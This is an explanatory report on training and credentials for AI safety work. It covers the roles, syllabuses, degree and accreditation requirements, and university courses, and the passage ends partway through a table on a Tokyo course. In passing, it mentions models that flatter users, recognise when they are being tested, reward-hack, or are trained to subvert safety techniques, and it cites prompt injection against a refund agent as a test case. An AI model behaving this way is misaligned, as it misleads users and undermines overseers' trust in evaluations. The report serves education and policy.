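# Degrees, fellowships and competency requirements for AI safety and alignment: what has been tried and how standards could be set

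## What work does AI safety training prepare people for?

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It draws mostly on computer science, but also uses a good deal of statistics, engineering, law and public policy. Ten years ago, a student who wanted to enter the field had little more than a reading list. People now enter through university courses, a few dedicated degrees, mentored fellowships and professional certificates, and governments have begun to ask what these people should be able to do.

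The training people need for AI safety work depends on the job. A researcher who studies deception in language models and a nurse who checks an AI system's suggestion before acting on it both do safety work, but they need very little of the same training.

### Four basic terms

Authors disagree about the field's vocabulary, which matters when turning a term into a curriculum. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that definitions across the literature are not equivalent and defines its terms for that document only.

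AI safety is the broadest term. For example, a developer that filters material about biological weapons out of a model's training data is doing safety work, even though the filtering requires no theory of the model's goals.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. For example, chatbots tend to flatter people and affirm false or dangerous beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. A team that retrains a chatbot to be honest instead is doing alignment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertises this kind of work in the job posting *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*. The role involves training language models towards honesty, better moral reasoning and good character. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the intentions may be those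 of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole, so a model can be aligned with one of them and misaligned with another.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In an "uplift study", for example, evaluators give two groups of volunteers the same task, let one group use an AI model and the other only the internet, and compare the results.

One definition of AI assurance is measuring, checking and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. The British Standards Institution sells this as a service. Its staff test a client's algorithms, models and datasets, and use an international standard to measure bias, so that people who did not build the system have some reason to rely on it. Casper and Mindermann instead define assurance as determining whether a system performs as intended, and include the system's specification, design and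 verification. A course in "AI assurance" could therefore be mostly auditing or mostly engineering, depending on which definition its teachers follow.

### Six jobs

An alignment researcher runs experiments on models to find out why they misbehave and what changes that. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, from the period of its Claude 4 models, describes one project in which researchers train a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and then measure how well it succeeds. The company asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research, and some familiarity with safety research. It conducts all interviews in Python. It says candidates do not need formal certifications or education credentials, but it also asks for a bachelor's degree in a related field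 or equivalent experience.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, divides the work between two roles. In its job description *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), it asks scientists to design experiments, write proposals and "poke holes in safety claims", and engineers to build the systems that make experiments fast. Both must be able to supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and check the quality of their work. These skills are new to job descriptions, and a syllabus even a few years old is unlikely to teach them.

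An evaluator of advanced models produces measurements that other people act on. At METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, an evaluator generally connects a new model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, runs it on a set of tasks, and reads the transcripts closely. The evaluator then makes graphs and writes up the results in different versions for developers, regulators and the public. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists the ability to spot bugs in transcripts as a required skill. This matters because a failure caused by a broken test environment is not evidence about the model's ability. An older METR job advertisement also includes designing the tasks and checking them against the performance of human volunteers.

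Evaluating AI models is harder than ordinary software testing for two reasons. Casper and Mindermann report that some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which undermines trust in the results. Some evaluations also require deep knowledge of another science. For one job on biological AI, AISI wants deep, hands-on experience with machine learning models for biology and the ability to brief senior officials.

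METR also shows how an employer can check competency without relying on credentials. Its jobs page describes one to three practical work tests and, ideally, a trial period of one to four weeks (METR, 2026). The first test takes under 45 minutes for some roles and up to three hours for others.

The safety engineer on a product has a job closer to traditional engineering. Casper and Mindermann set out research priorities rather than job descriptions, but the steps they borrow from safety engineering fit this role well. Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The engineer first specifies that the agent may look up an order and refund up to £50, then designs a system that meets this specification, for instance by giving the agent no access to any other payment system. The next step is verification, which means checking whether the system meets the specification, including when a customer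 hides instructions to the agent inside a message (a "prompt injection"). Validation means checking whether the specification itself was right, since an agent could obey the £50 limit and still refund the wrong people.

This engineer mostly applies existing methods. Casper and Mindermann write that many recent AI incidents were preventable with known methods, and that developers lack incentives to adopt them. If they are right, this job requires thoroughness and enough standing within the company to delay a launch much more than it requires originality.

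An auditor reviews whether an organisation or system conforms to a standard, policy or law. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees agreed that assurance professionals should show technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply it. The sample is small, but the British government reached similar conclusions with the Alan Turing Institute. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that every audit role requires knowledge of risks and mitigations, of regulation and ethics, and of the sector in which the system operates. Auditors must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.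 Technical auditors also need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

Governance specialists decide, or help others decide, what an organisation must do about risk. Inside a company, they keep a register of risks with a named owner for each, set the thresholds at which the company must act, and make sure that staff report incidents. Inside a government, they design the rules. The nearest evidence on the skills they need comes from the UK roadmap, which reports that people who audit governance rely more on leadership and strategy than their technical colleagues do. This finding applies to people who write the policies only by analogy.

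People who oversee deployed AI systems may never think of their job as AI safety. One example is a loan officer who reviews an AI system's recommendations before the bank acts on them. Bengio and colleagues call this arrangement a "human in the loop", in which a person keeps decision-making authority by approving actions before the system executes them. Its characteristic failure is automation bias, which they define as people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny of the output. An overseer therefore has to know the underlying work well enough to notice a wrong answer, know where the system tends to fail, and have the time and authority to refuse. Programming skill doesn't help an overseer decide when to stop a system, though a safety engineer needs it to build the stop mechanism.

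### From a reading list to a field

The first training materials were written for only one of these jobs. In August 2016 Jan Leike, with contributions from David Krueger, Victoria Krakovna and others, wrote *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. It was meant for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science, and for people from other disciplines who were thinking of moving into technical safety work. Nearly everything in it was standard university material, including textbooks on machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from a numeric reward), deep learning and game theory. It also covered philosophy, and it listed formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that hardware or software meets its specification, under "more remotely related". Leike pointed doctoral students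 to four papers for research problems in safety itself.

Leike's career advice was consistent with the reading. He described a PhD as usually a prerequisite for a research job, and told students to build expertise in an established area first and turn to safety in the last year or two of the doctorate. Anthropic's more relaxed attitude to credentials suggests that requirements have since loosened, at least at one employer. 80,000 Hours now marks the page as out of date, saying in an April 2024 note that the field has progressed substantially and referring readers to newer courses in alignment and governance.

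Those courses grew out of reading groups. A student effective altruism group in Cambridge wrote a syllabus called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which organisers elsewhere adapted. One adaptation, the anonymous *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, opens with a week on what artificial general intelligence might be. Reynolds took an eight-week course in 2021 and facilitated later rounds. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds (2023) puts the reading and discussion at about 30 hours. That is roughly one of the 60 credits in a full-time year at a European university.

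Fellowships, which pay selected people to do mentored research or policy work for a fixed term, then developed alongside the reading groups and gave people the practice that reading could not. But MATS, one of these fellowships, found that its summer 2023 researchers were much better at writing concrete plans than at explaining why their research would reduce risk, and it ran weekly strategy discussions for the following winter's group. University courses and dedicated degrees in AI safety came later.

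### Why one syllabus cannot serve all six

Leike's list would still teach an alignment researcher or an evaluator much of the mathematics they need. A safety engineer would benefit mainly from the formal methods, which Leike treated as peripheral. An auditor who worked through every book on the list would learn no law or risk management, and a loan officer who did the same would be no better at catching a bad recommendation.

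MAIA, a student AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes a broader curriculum for its eight-week reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). It ranges from neural networks through deceptive models and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) to liability law and American export controls on China. Participants have no work to do outside the weekly meetings. This seems sensible for an introduction, and it would help a newcomer choose among the jobs. But it cannot prepare anyone to do one of them, because people learn to run experiments and audits by doing them.

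These roles could reasonably share some training. Researchers and evaluators overlap so much that one technical programme could probably train both, and auditors and governance specialists both need to know law and risk management. Groves and colleagues propose modular tracks to handle the differences. Assurance professionals would show general competencies, such as working with risk management processes, and then add specialised ones, since assurance in finance requires different knowledge from assurance in social media. That seems right for assurance, but it leaves out overseers, whose training belongs mostly with the profession they already practise. A doctor would train mainly in medicine and a loan officer in lending, with added instruction on the particular AI system.

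### Courses, certificates and licences

Whatever a syllabus contains, someone has to vouch for the result of the training. The terms for this are easy to confuse, and older professions use all of them.

| Instrument | What it is | In medicine or accountancy |
|---|---|---|
| Course | Teaching on one subject | A module on tax law |
| Degree | A long programme of study that a university examines | A medical degree |
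| Fellowship | Funded, selective, fixed-term work under a mentor, usually without a degree | A doctor's further specialist training after residency |
| Certificate of completion | A record that someone finished a course | Proof of attendance at a one-day update on new drugs |
| Professional certification | A body's statement, after assessment, that a person meets a standard; it usually expires | Board certification in cardiology |
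| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an organisation is competent to certify, test, inspect or teach | Recognition of a medical school |
| Licence | Permission, which the law requires, to do a kind of work | A state licence to practise medicine |

The Institute for Credentialing Excellence, an American body that sets standards for both certificate and certification programmes, warns in *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* that people often use the two words interchangeably. Under its definition, which NCBAC reproduces in *What is the Difference between a Certificate Course and Professional Certification?*, a certificate programme teaches a course, tests people on what it taught, and gives the certificate only to those who took the course and passed the test. Such a certificate can therefore be more demanding than a certificate of completion, which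 may require only attendance.

A certification programme tests the knowledge, skills and abilities that a particular job requires, according to the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *Professional Certification vs. Certificate Program*. The test should not depend on any one provider's course, so candidates who learned the work elsewhere can take it too. Someone who finishes an AI safety reading group could claim a certificate of completion, but it would not show that they can run an evaluation.

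Certification is usually voluntary and private, whereas a licence is compulsory and issued by the state. In practice the two overlap. *Certification, Certificate, and Licensure Exams*, a guide from a testing company, notes that some US states require for a licence the same certification that is optional in others. *Understanding certificates, certificate programs and certification*, from the Kentucky Commission on Proprietary Education, uses "certification" for passing a state board's test, as in medicine and accounting, which most people would call licensing. Groves and colleagues note that some countries also protect the title of accountant by law.

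Accreditation applies to organisations and may not involve assessing anyone's skills. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national accreditation body, has been piloting accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's internal arrangements for handling AI. The service accredits the certifying firm, and the firm certifies the company's arrangements, but neither examines the company's engineers.

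The UK government describes professional certification as an opportunity to develop knowledge in a subject, which is close to what the American institute calls a certificate programme. It uses "registration" for the assessment of someone's existing skills against a professional standard. So in a British policy paper, "certified AI auditors" may mean people who have taken a course, while in an American job advertisement it may mean people who have passed an independent test.

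## What do computer science, AI and digital engineering degrees already teach about safety?

A new evaluator or safety engineer usually has a degree in computing or engineering, so what those degrees cover determines how much a safety programme still has to teach. Students learn much of the mathematics and programming that technical safety work requires, and some must take a course in AI ethics. But the main curriculum guidelines for AI and the American accreditation rules let each university decide whether students learn how a model might deceive the people testing it.

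### What American AI majors require

Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, tried to find every undergraduate AI programme in American computing departments. Their software used search engines to find candidate pages and a language model to pick out the right departments. About a third of the first links were wrong, so people checked the links and found the missing ones by hand. The search covered 569 four-year institutions, which produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. Of these institutions, 249 offered at least one AI major, minor, certificate or concentration (a specialisation within another degree). The search would miss a safety programme in a philosophy department or policy school.

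The number of AI majors rose from 62 at the end of January 2026 to 73 in April. Muzny and colleagues analysed the 66 majors with complete public requirements and scaled each one to 120 credits, the usual length of an American bachelor's degree.

| Credits in an AI major | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements of the major | 65.5 | 36 | 106.7 |
| Required AI courses | 18.1 | 3 | 42 |
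| Elective AI courses | 9.9 | 0 | 27 |
| Required computing courses outside AI | 19.3 | 3 | 39 |

One credit is roughly an hour of class a week for a semester, and most courses carry three. The average major therefore requires about six AI courses, but one programme requires only one and another requires fourteen. Programmes with few required AI credits often leave more to electives or lean towards data science. An employer cannot tell from the degree's name which kind of programme a graduate took.

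Of the 66 majors, 92% require a course in general AI and 77% require one in machine learning, but only 25 (37.9%) require a course on responsible or ethical AI. Of the 87 minors, 21 (24.1%) require a course on responsible or ethical AI.

The researchers sorted AI courses into 13 categories, none of which is safety. They would have had to count a course on AI safety under ethics or "miscellaneous", so the survey doesn't show what share of majors require one. That share is probably far below 37.9%, because AI ethics courses tend to concentrate on fairness, privacy and social impact. The survey also relied on lists of requirements, so it would miss three weeks on how models fail within a machine learning course.

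### What the curriculum guidelines ask for

Most computing students take a general computer science degree. The best-known description of what it should contain is CS2023, produced by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. ACM's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the task force kept the topics every graduate must know to a minimum so that departments could choose where to specialise.

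That core takes 270 hours of teaching. In the full guidelines, ACM (2025) gives 55 of these hours to mathematics and statistics, 18 to society, ethics and the profession, 12 (4.4%) to AI and 6 to security.

ACM's chapter on AI, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, divides the 12 hours into 4 for machine learning, 3 for applications and social impact, and 5 for search, knowledge representation and general issues. It contains no topic called safety or alignment, but some of the core is useful for safety work. Students learn to test a model on data not used in training, to look for what can go wrong in an evaluation, and to deal with badly specified problems, which are among the main concerns of alignment.

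The three hours on applications and social impact have to cover one in-depth application, image generators, large language models and six social topics, which is only 20 minutes each if the lecturer divides the time evenly. Human oversight shares one of those slots with regulation and legal requirements. Optional topics include interpretability, adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it) and inverse reinforcement learning (in which a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour).

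Some AI specialists thought the draft out of date for other reasons. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) includes a comment that it looked "very archaic", because nearly everything in the field is now deep learning, and that students taught from it would not find jobs in AI. By then the committee had invited 11 outside reviewers to examine the AI chapter across the two earlier drafts, and had received two reviews. The committee foresaw part of the problem and told lecturers to consider recent advances themselves. New editions appear roughly once a decade, and this one gives ChatGPT and Bard as its examples of language models.

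It is unclear how closely universities follow these guidelines. Eaton and Epstein write in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that research universities, liberal arts colleges and community colleges use them worldwide. Muzny and colleagues found no documented case of a university applying them to its whole curriculum. Departments probably consult the parts they need.

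CS2023 may be more useful to safety educators for its method of describing competencies than for its list of topics. A department starts with a task that someone in a particular job might have to do, then writes a statement of how a graduate would go about it, and lists the knowledge, skills and dispositions the task needs. The skills are limited to four verbs: explain, apply, evaluate and develop. Here is how a department might fill in the format for a safety engineer:

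- Task: check that a shop's AI agent cannot refund more than £50.
- Competency statement: design test conversations, including some with hidden instructions, run them against the agent, and report the failure rate with its uncertainty.
- Knowledge: machine learning evaluation, security, statistics.
- Skills: apply and evaluate.
- Dispositions: meticulous, persistent.

ACM suggests generating tasks by combining a component (such as a program), an activity (such as "evaluate") and a constraint. Its sample constraints include security, reliability and cost but not safety, though a department can add its own.

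### What accreditors require

Accreditors have more leverage than guideline writers, because a department that ignores an accreditor's criteria can lose its accreditation. ABET, a nonprofit, is the main accreditor of computing and engineering degrees in the United States. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) requires every accredited bachelor's degree to include at least 30 credits of computing. Those credits must cover security and privacy, the impact of computing on individuals and society, and a substantial project. Graduates must also be able to make informed judgments based on legal and ethical principles.

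ABET's criteria also require a degree called computer science to include at least 40 credits of computer science and 15 of mathematics and statistics. They don't require any AI. CSAB, the lead society for these criteria within ABET, considered a proposal to require "substantial coverage" of AI, but its board voted in February 2025 not to advance it after reviewing public comments (CSAB, 2026).

ABET has instead drafted separate criteria for degrees with AI or machine learning in their title. These would require 42 credits of AI coursework and 9 of mathematics and statistics. The AI coursework includes programming and algorithms, so it is broader than the "required AI courses" in the table above. The average AI major has about 47 credits of AI and computing combined and would probably meet the 42-credit requirement. "Ethics and responsible AI" is one of seven fundamental topics, with no minimum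 number of hours.

Under the first draft, graduates had to be able to design and implement AI solutions. The July 2026 text, in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), added "evaluate". This small change is the one closest to safety work, since an accredited programme must assess whether its students attain each outcome. CSAB (2026) expected a final vote on 6 November 2026. If approved, the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027.

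A separate proposal would add the responsible use of AI to the topics required in every accredited computing degree, according to CSAB (2026). ABET will decide on it in autumn 2027. Responsible use is a different subject from AI safety. Learning when to trust a coding assistant and when to disclose its help is worthwhile, but it does not teach a student to test whether a model conceals its abilities.

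The word "safety" appears in neither ABET's general criteria for computing bachelor's degrees nor its draft criteria for AI. By contrast, ABET's *2026-2027 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* requires graduates to consider public health, safety and welfare when they design something. It also includes specific criteria for fire protection engineering, a degree about preventing one type of harm.

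Among the computing criteria, those for cybersecurity come closest to covering how an evaluator needs to think. They require students to apply concepts of risk and "adversarial thinking", which means working out how an opponent would defeat a system. A cybersecurity degree with a machine learning course might prepare an evaluator who tries to break a model's safeguards better than an AI degree with an ethics course.

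### What AI teachers want students to learn

University staff who teach AI mostly want ethics to be taught more, and more widely. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 online roundtables that the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, held with 202 experts. Sixty-four of the experts, including six from industry, discussed what students should learn.

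For a dedicated AI major, many of the experts wanted a strong base in linear algebra, calculus, probability, statistics and discrete mathematics. They also wanted students to learn both machine learning and older AI based on logic and search, and to complete a final project that runs from defining a problem to evaluating the result. They wanted the general computing degree to require one foundational AI course. In an earlier survey by the same association, 60% of responding departments did not require any AI course in that degree.

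The experts agreed that every AI course should include ethics. Some cited graduates who had taken a single ethics course, for one credit or as an elective, and felt unprepared at work. The experts named fairness, bias, privacy, where data comes from, the environmental impact of training, and the effect of data centres on nearby communities as topics. These are important, but none of them is about a capable system pursuing the wrong goal or whether a safety test can be trusted.

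Two of their other recommendations are closer to what safety employers ask for. They wanted students to learn the whole life cycle of an AI system, including deployment, monitoring and maintenance. They also thought advanced students should spend less time writing code from scratch and more time criticising, testing and debugging AI-written code. The British AI Security Institute already asks its recruits for something similar.

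Cowit and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to summarise the transcripts, and acknowledge that they could not rule out invented content. Two coders compared random one-minute segments with the summaries, and one author read every transcript. The results are a reasonable guide to what committed AI teachers think, but not to what works in a classroom. The Computing Research Association followed up with design workshops for 29 people from 29 institutions, and published the recommendations as *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026). Participants worked backwards from what students should be able to do at the end.

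Courses that already combine technical and social content do so unevenly. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six courses in depth for technical content, harms to society, and professional skills such as communication and critical evaluation. Technical content was generally strong. All six courses covered harms, but some never traced them to a choice about data, design or testing. Professional skills were the weakest, because courses often expected students to pick them up from projects and rarely assessed them.

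Zare and colleagues studied only six courses, which they picked partly because they dealt with social impact. They excluded purely technical courses, so ordinary AI teaching probably covers harms less well. The best-integrated courses used a case or project in which students had to handle the system, the harm and the professional skill in one assignment. This format suits safety well, since an assignment could ask students to find a failure in a model, explain its cause, and write a one-page recommendation on whether to release the model.

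### Digital engineering

"Digital engineering" has two meanings. In large engineering projects, it means using linked digital models of a system from its design to its operation. If the designers of an aircraft change the wing, the linked models show the effect on weight and fuel use, and engineers can see which tests to repeat. "Digital engineering" is also the name of some computing degrees and faculties, such as the Digital Engineering Faculty at the University of Potsdam in Germany. Someone who reads "digital engineering degree" in a job application needs to find out which meaning applies.

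The US Defense Department promotes digital engineering as an engineering discipline, and its competency framework includes modelling, verification and validation. Verification and validation carry over to AI safety almost unchanged. Digital engineers are used to doing both and to keeping a record that links every requirement to a test. An auditor could follow such a record for an AI agent as easily as for an aircraft.

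The modelling skills taught in digital engineering apply in part to AI safety. Digital engineers can simulate an AI system's surroundings, such as a shop with invented customers and no real money, and run a refund agent there thousands of times. They also know that a simulation supports a decision only if it resembles reality closely enough. This matters more for AI than for aircraft, because an AI model, unlike a wing, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

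The ability to model the system itself does not carry over to AI. Engineers can predict how a wing will bend from physics and measurements of the material, but no comparably strong theory predicts what a language model will do with an input nobody has tried. Passing a thousand tests therefore supports a much narrower conclusion for a language model than it would for a wing. Digital engineers would also have to learn how training changes a model's behaviour, how to examine its internal workings, and how to run experiments with human participants.

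AI engineering degrees fall between the two meanings. According to *Engineering for the Artificial Intelligence Demand* (2026), many new engineering programmes derive from traditional disciplines, and AI is one of the few areas where a university can write a curriculum from scratch. *Designing an Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Engineering* (Schleiss, Manukjan and colleagues, 2025) evaluates one such bachelor's degree, run jointly by five universities. It lasts seven semesters and carries 210 European credits. Students take engineering, mathematics, computing and AI together for four semesters, then specialise in a field such as manufacturing or health technology.

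The researchers compared the competencies the degree was meant to produce with its published module descriptions, and marked each competency as covered, partly covered or absent. The curriculum focused more on developing AI systems and building prototypes than on deploying, monitoring and maintaining them. Only one project module taught students to work with servers and cloud applications. Two compulsory modules deal most directly with safety and ethics, one on explainable and secure AI and one on ethics. Both come in the fourth semester, and together they carry 10 credits, just under 5% of the degree. The specialisations do not explicitly cover ethics again.

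Schleiss and colleagues also held focus groups with 19 people, who rated on a five-point scale how well the curriculum fitted its aims. The eight lecturers who had helped to design it gave an average of 4.5, the five industry experts 3.8 and the six other lecturers 3.2. Twelve participants named missing content, including deployment and generative AI, and eight worried about overloading students. One of the designers expected graduates to build only prototypes, not commercial systems, which helps to explain the curriculum's emphasis.

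This gap matters because most safety engineering happens around and after a launch, when someone has to watch for failures and be able to switch the system off. The evaluation looked only at the plan for the degree, before there were student results, so individual lecturers may fill the gap in practice. Adding safety content would also raise the interviewees' concern about overload.

### Finding room for three credits

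Consider an invented but ordinary computer science degree of 120 credits that only just meets ABET's minimums.

| Part of the degree | Credits |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 40 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 15 |
| Science | 8 |
| General education | 42 |
| Free electives | 15 |

The department wants every student to take a 3-credit technical course in AI safety. Such a course takes about 135 hours, 45 of them in class, compared with 30 hours for the reading courses described earlier.

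The department cannot cut mathematics without falling below ABET's minimum. The university usually controls general education, and the science courses meet ABET's requirement that students practise the scientific method outside computing. A technical safety course would probably count as computer science, so it could replace another computing course, but most of the 40 computing credits cover subjects that ABET lists by name, such as algorithms, operating systems and networking. The easiest way to make room is to cut electives from 15 credits to 12.

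A technical safety course would take up more of the degree than that, because its students need to understand machine learning. In CS2023's sample curriculum, a machine learning course assumes programming, data structures, algorithms, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics. Many computer science degrees do not require machine learning, so this department would have to add that course as well. Together, the two courses would take 6 credits, or 40% of the student's free choice. Because of the prerequisites, few students could start the safety course before their third year.

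The department could save 3 credits by dropping the machine learning requirement and teaching safety through reading and discussion. Such a course could also replace the one on computing and society, as long as it still covered privacy and professional ethics. But students would no longer run experiments on models, which is the main work of researchers and evaluators.

A safety course fits more easily into an AI major. Most AI majors already require machine learning, so the course would take up 3 of the 9.9 elective AI credits in the average programme. Majors that require an ethics course could also split it between ethics and safety, which would add no credits but leave about seven weeks for each subject.

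### Four ways to add safety to a degree

The table compares a required course with three other ways to teach safety in a degree. A track or certificate is assumed to consist of three to five 3-credit courses.

| Approach | Credits | Prerequisites | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| New required course | 3, or 6 if students must also add machine learning | Programming, probability, machine learning | One lecturer who knows the research |
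| Safety inside existing courses | None extra | Only those of the existing course | Some training for every lecturer involved |
| Specialisation track | 9 to 15, from electives | Machine learning early in the track | Probably two or more specialists |
| Add-on certificate | 9 to 15, on top of the degree | Depends on the audience | As for a track, unless it reuses existing courses |

Teaching safety inside existing courses costs the least and reaches every student. A software engineering lecturer could have students attack an AI agent with hidden instructions. A statistics lecturer could have students calculate that an agent that passes 300 independent tests without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence (the rule is to divide 3 by the number of tests). When a company claims its model "passed all our safety tests", a student who has done this calculation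 will know to ask how many tests it ran. Three hours in each of four courses would make 12 hours, as much as CS2023 gives to the whole of AI.

Writers on AI ethics education tend to favour this approach. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, conclude from the literature that ethics teaching works best inside technical courses, because students see its relevance. Yet they also write that the field lacks robust evidence on which teaching methods work. The case for teaching ethics this way is therefore plausible but unproven, and the case for teaching safety this way depends on an analogy with ethics. The main risk is that every lecturer mentions safety but nobody examines it, which is roughly what Zare and colleagues found with professional skills.

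A specialisation track gives students enough time to study safety in depth, and suits those who know they want to be researchers or evaluators. Tracks are also quick to set up. Muzny and colleagues found 118 AI concentrations, more than any other type of AI programme. They suggest this is because a new degree can take one or two years to get university approval. But a 9-credit safety track would use nearly all the elective AI credits in the average AI major, and would not fit in a major that has none.

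An add-on certificate doesn't replace existing courses, so it appeals to departments that cannot agree on what to cut. It can also admit graduates and students of law or medicine, if the prerequisites allow. The University of Florida offers certificates that students can stack. A certificate takes extra time and often extra money, so most students who enrol will already be interested in the subject. The content may also be thin unless someone specifies it. Of the 87 AI minors in the survey, 59 specify only one required course, and an employer would learn very little from a safety certificate built the same way.

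Universities may lack the staff to teach more about safety, whatever the merits of these arguments. In the Computing Research Association's earlier survey, 95% of the departments that answered said the top obstacle to teaching more AI was a lack of people to teach it. Only 56 of the 149 departments invited took part, and all 149 were large, so small colleges may well find it harder to get staff. Lecturers who specialise in safety must be scarcer still. ABET expects lecturers to be competent and current in what they teach, but at the roundtables some AI lecturers admitted that they and their colleagues had no training in teaching ethics.

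A department with one lecturer who knows the field would probably do best to have that person write exercises that colleagues can use in their own courses, and teach one elective for students who want more. A track makes sense where a university already has a safety research group, whose members can teach it and supervise the projects.

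## What do university courses in AI safety teach, and what do students learn from them?

Some universities already teach AI safety as a single elective. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, read the public syllabuses of several such courses before designing their own in Tokyo. They found that the leading courses had the same three parts:

- How models work: machine learning, and the models that generate text and images.
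- Safety concepts: robustness (whether a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability and alignment.
- Evaluation practice: designing tests, analysing failures and proposing fixes.

Suppose a class studies a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Students would learn why a language model can make up a dose, an error researchers call hallucination, and then write questions with known answers to measure how often the chatbot does it.

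Courses vary widely in how much testing students do themselves. In Japan, Tan and colleagues found mostly courses on ethics and AI literacy, with little technical practice. They call their comparison illustrative, and a syllabus shows only what the lecturer planned.

### Six courses compared

| Course | Level and prerequisites | Coding | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 (autumn 2025) | Undergraduate; optional recap of machine learning | Optional, in the project | Weekly quizzes, a project (a third of the grade), two peer reviews (a twelfth) |
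| Princeton COS597Q (autumn 2023) | Graduate, open to undergraduates; a machine learning course | None listed | Presentations on the readings |
| Berkeley's student-led course (2024) | Undergraduate | Two or three small projects | Readings, reflections and the projects |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783 (2025) | Graduate | Yes, though the amount varies by section | Assignments and projects |
| Hong Kong CCAI9003 | General education; none listed | None listed | Coursework, mostly written |
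| Oxford's five-day intensive (October 2025) | Doctoral; probability, optimisation, deep learning, Python | Afternoon labs | Taking part in the labs, and a 1,500-word report |

The rows for Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon rely on Tan and colleagues, and the others mainly on the universities' own pages, which do not always match Tan and colleagues' descriptions. Tan and colleagues count Stanford's CS120 among the courses that require substantial technical practice. But students can submit a literature review or policy recommendations as their final project (Stanford, 2025), so someone could probably pass without running an experiment. Tan and colleagues also write that Princeton's seminar includes coding projects that replicate technical papers, but Princeton's *AI Safety & Alignment* mentions student presentations and no coding projects. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant has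 ever tested a model should ask to see the project.

The University of Hong Kong's *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence*, run by a philosopher, concentrates on catastrophic risk. It takes 132 hours, about the same as the three-credit American course described earlier, and 60 of those hours are for reading and self-study. Students write case analyses, issue papers and a design proposal. One intended outcome is competence in "concepts related to safety engineering", which is a weaker aim than competence in safety engineering. The course would be a reasonable start for a governance specialist.

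Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) has three hours of lectures and three hours of labs a day from Monday to Thursday, then a day of guest speakers. Any Oxford student can attend the lectures, but only doctoral students in the AIMS programme can take the labs. Monday's lab covers how simple simulated agents exploit badly written goals, and Tuesday's covers training methods that use human feedback or written principles. On Wednesday students use activation patching, which swaps pieces of a language model's internal activity between runs to find out which parts produce an answer. Thursday's lab is a policy exercise. With one lab per topic, students can try each method once but don't have time to become good at it.

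Lecturers revise these courses quickly. The 2025 version of CS120 has one lecture on interpretability, down from two in Stanford (2024), and new sessions on AI and mental health, combining many people's preferences into one decision, and formal methods.

Princeton's seminar dates from autumn 2023, according to Hazan's *Teaching* page. By spring 2025 Peter Henderson was teaching a newer course, Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), in which a team research project counts for half the grade and debates about papers count for 35%. In each debate, one student presents a paper, two defend it and two criticise it. Critics who find the experiments unconvincing must name the experiment that is missing. This is good practice for evaluators, who have to decide whether a result supports a claim.

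Harvard offered its first AI safety course in autumn 2025 and is running it again in 2026. Barak (2026) lists autumn 2026 lectures on topics including AI's hacking abilities, the use of AI to improve AI, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task intended.

### Seven mornings in Tokyo

Tan and colleagues give the fullest published account of a single AI safety course. They taught it in 2024 to 35 students at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo, in seven sessions of 3.5 hours. It is a graduate course in science and engineering that also admits exchange students, including undergraduates. Its 24.5 hours are close to Oxford's 24 hours of lectures and labs, but the Shibaura students did no programming.

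The course had five objectives. By the end, students should be able to:

1. explain the basic ideas of machine learning and the building blocks of generative models;
2. describe how developers train these models and where failures arise;
3. distinguish the main safety concepts;
4. draft hypotheses about risk, choose suitable tests and propose fixes in proportion to the risk;
5. present the evidence in a report and a group talk.

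| Week | Teaching | What students did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning basics | Reading notes |
| 2 | Neural networks and simple generative models | Group discussion of how training works and goes wrong |
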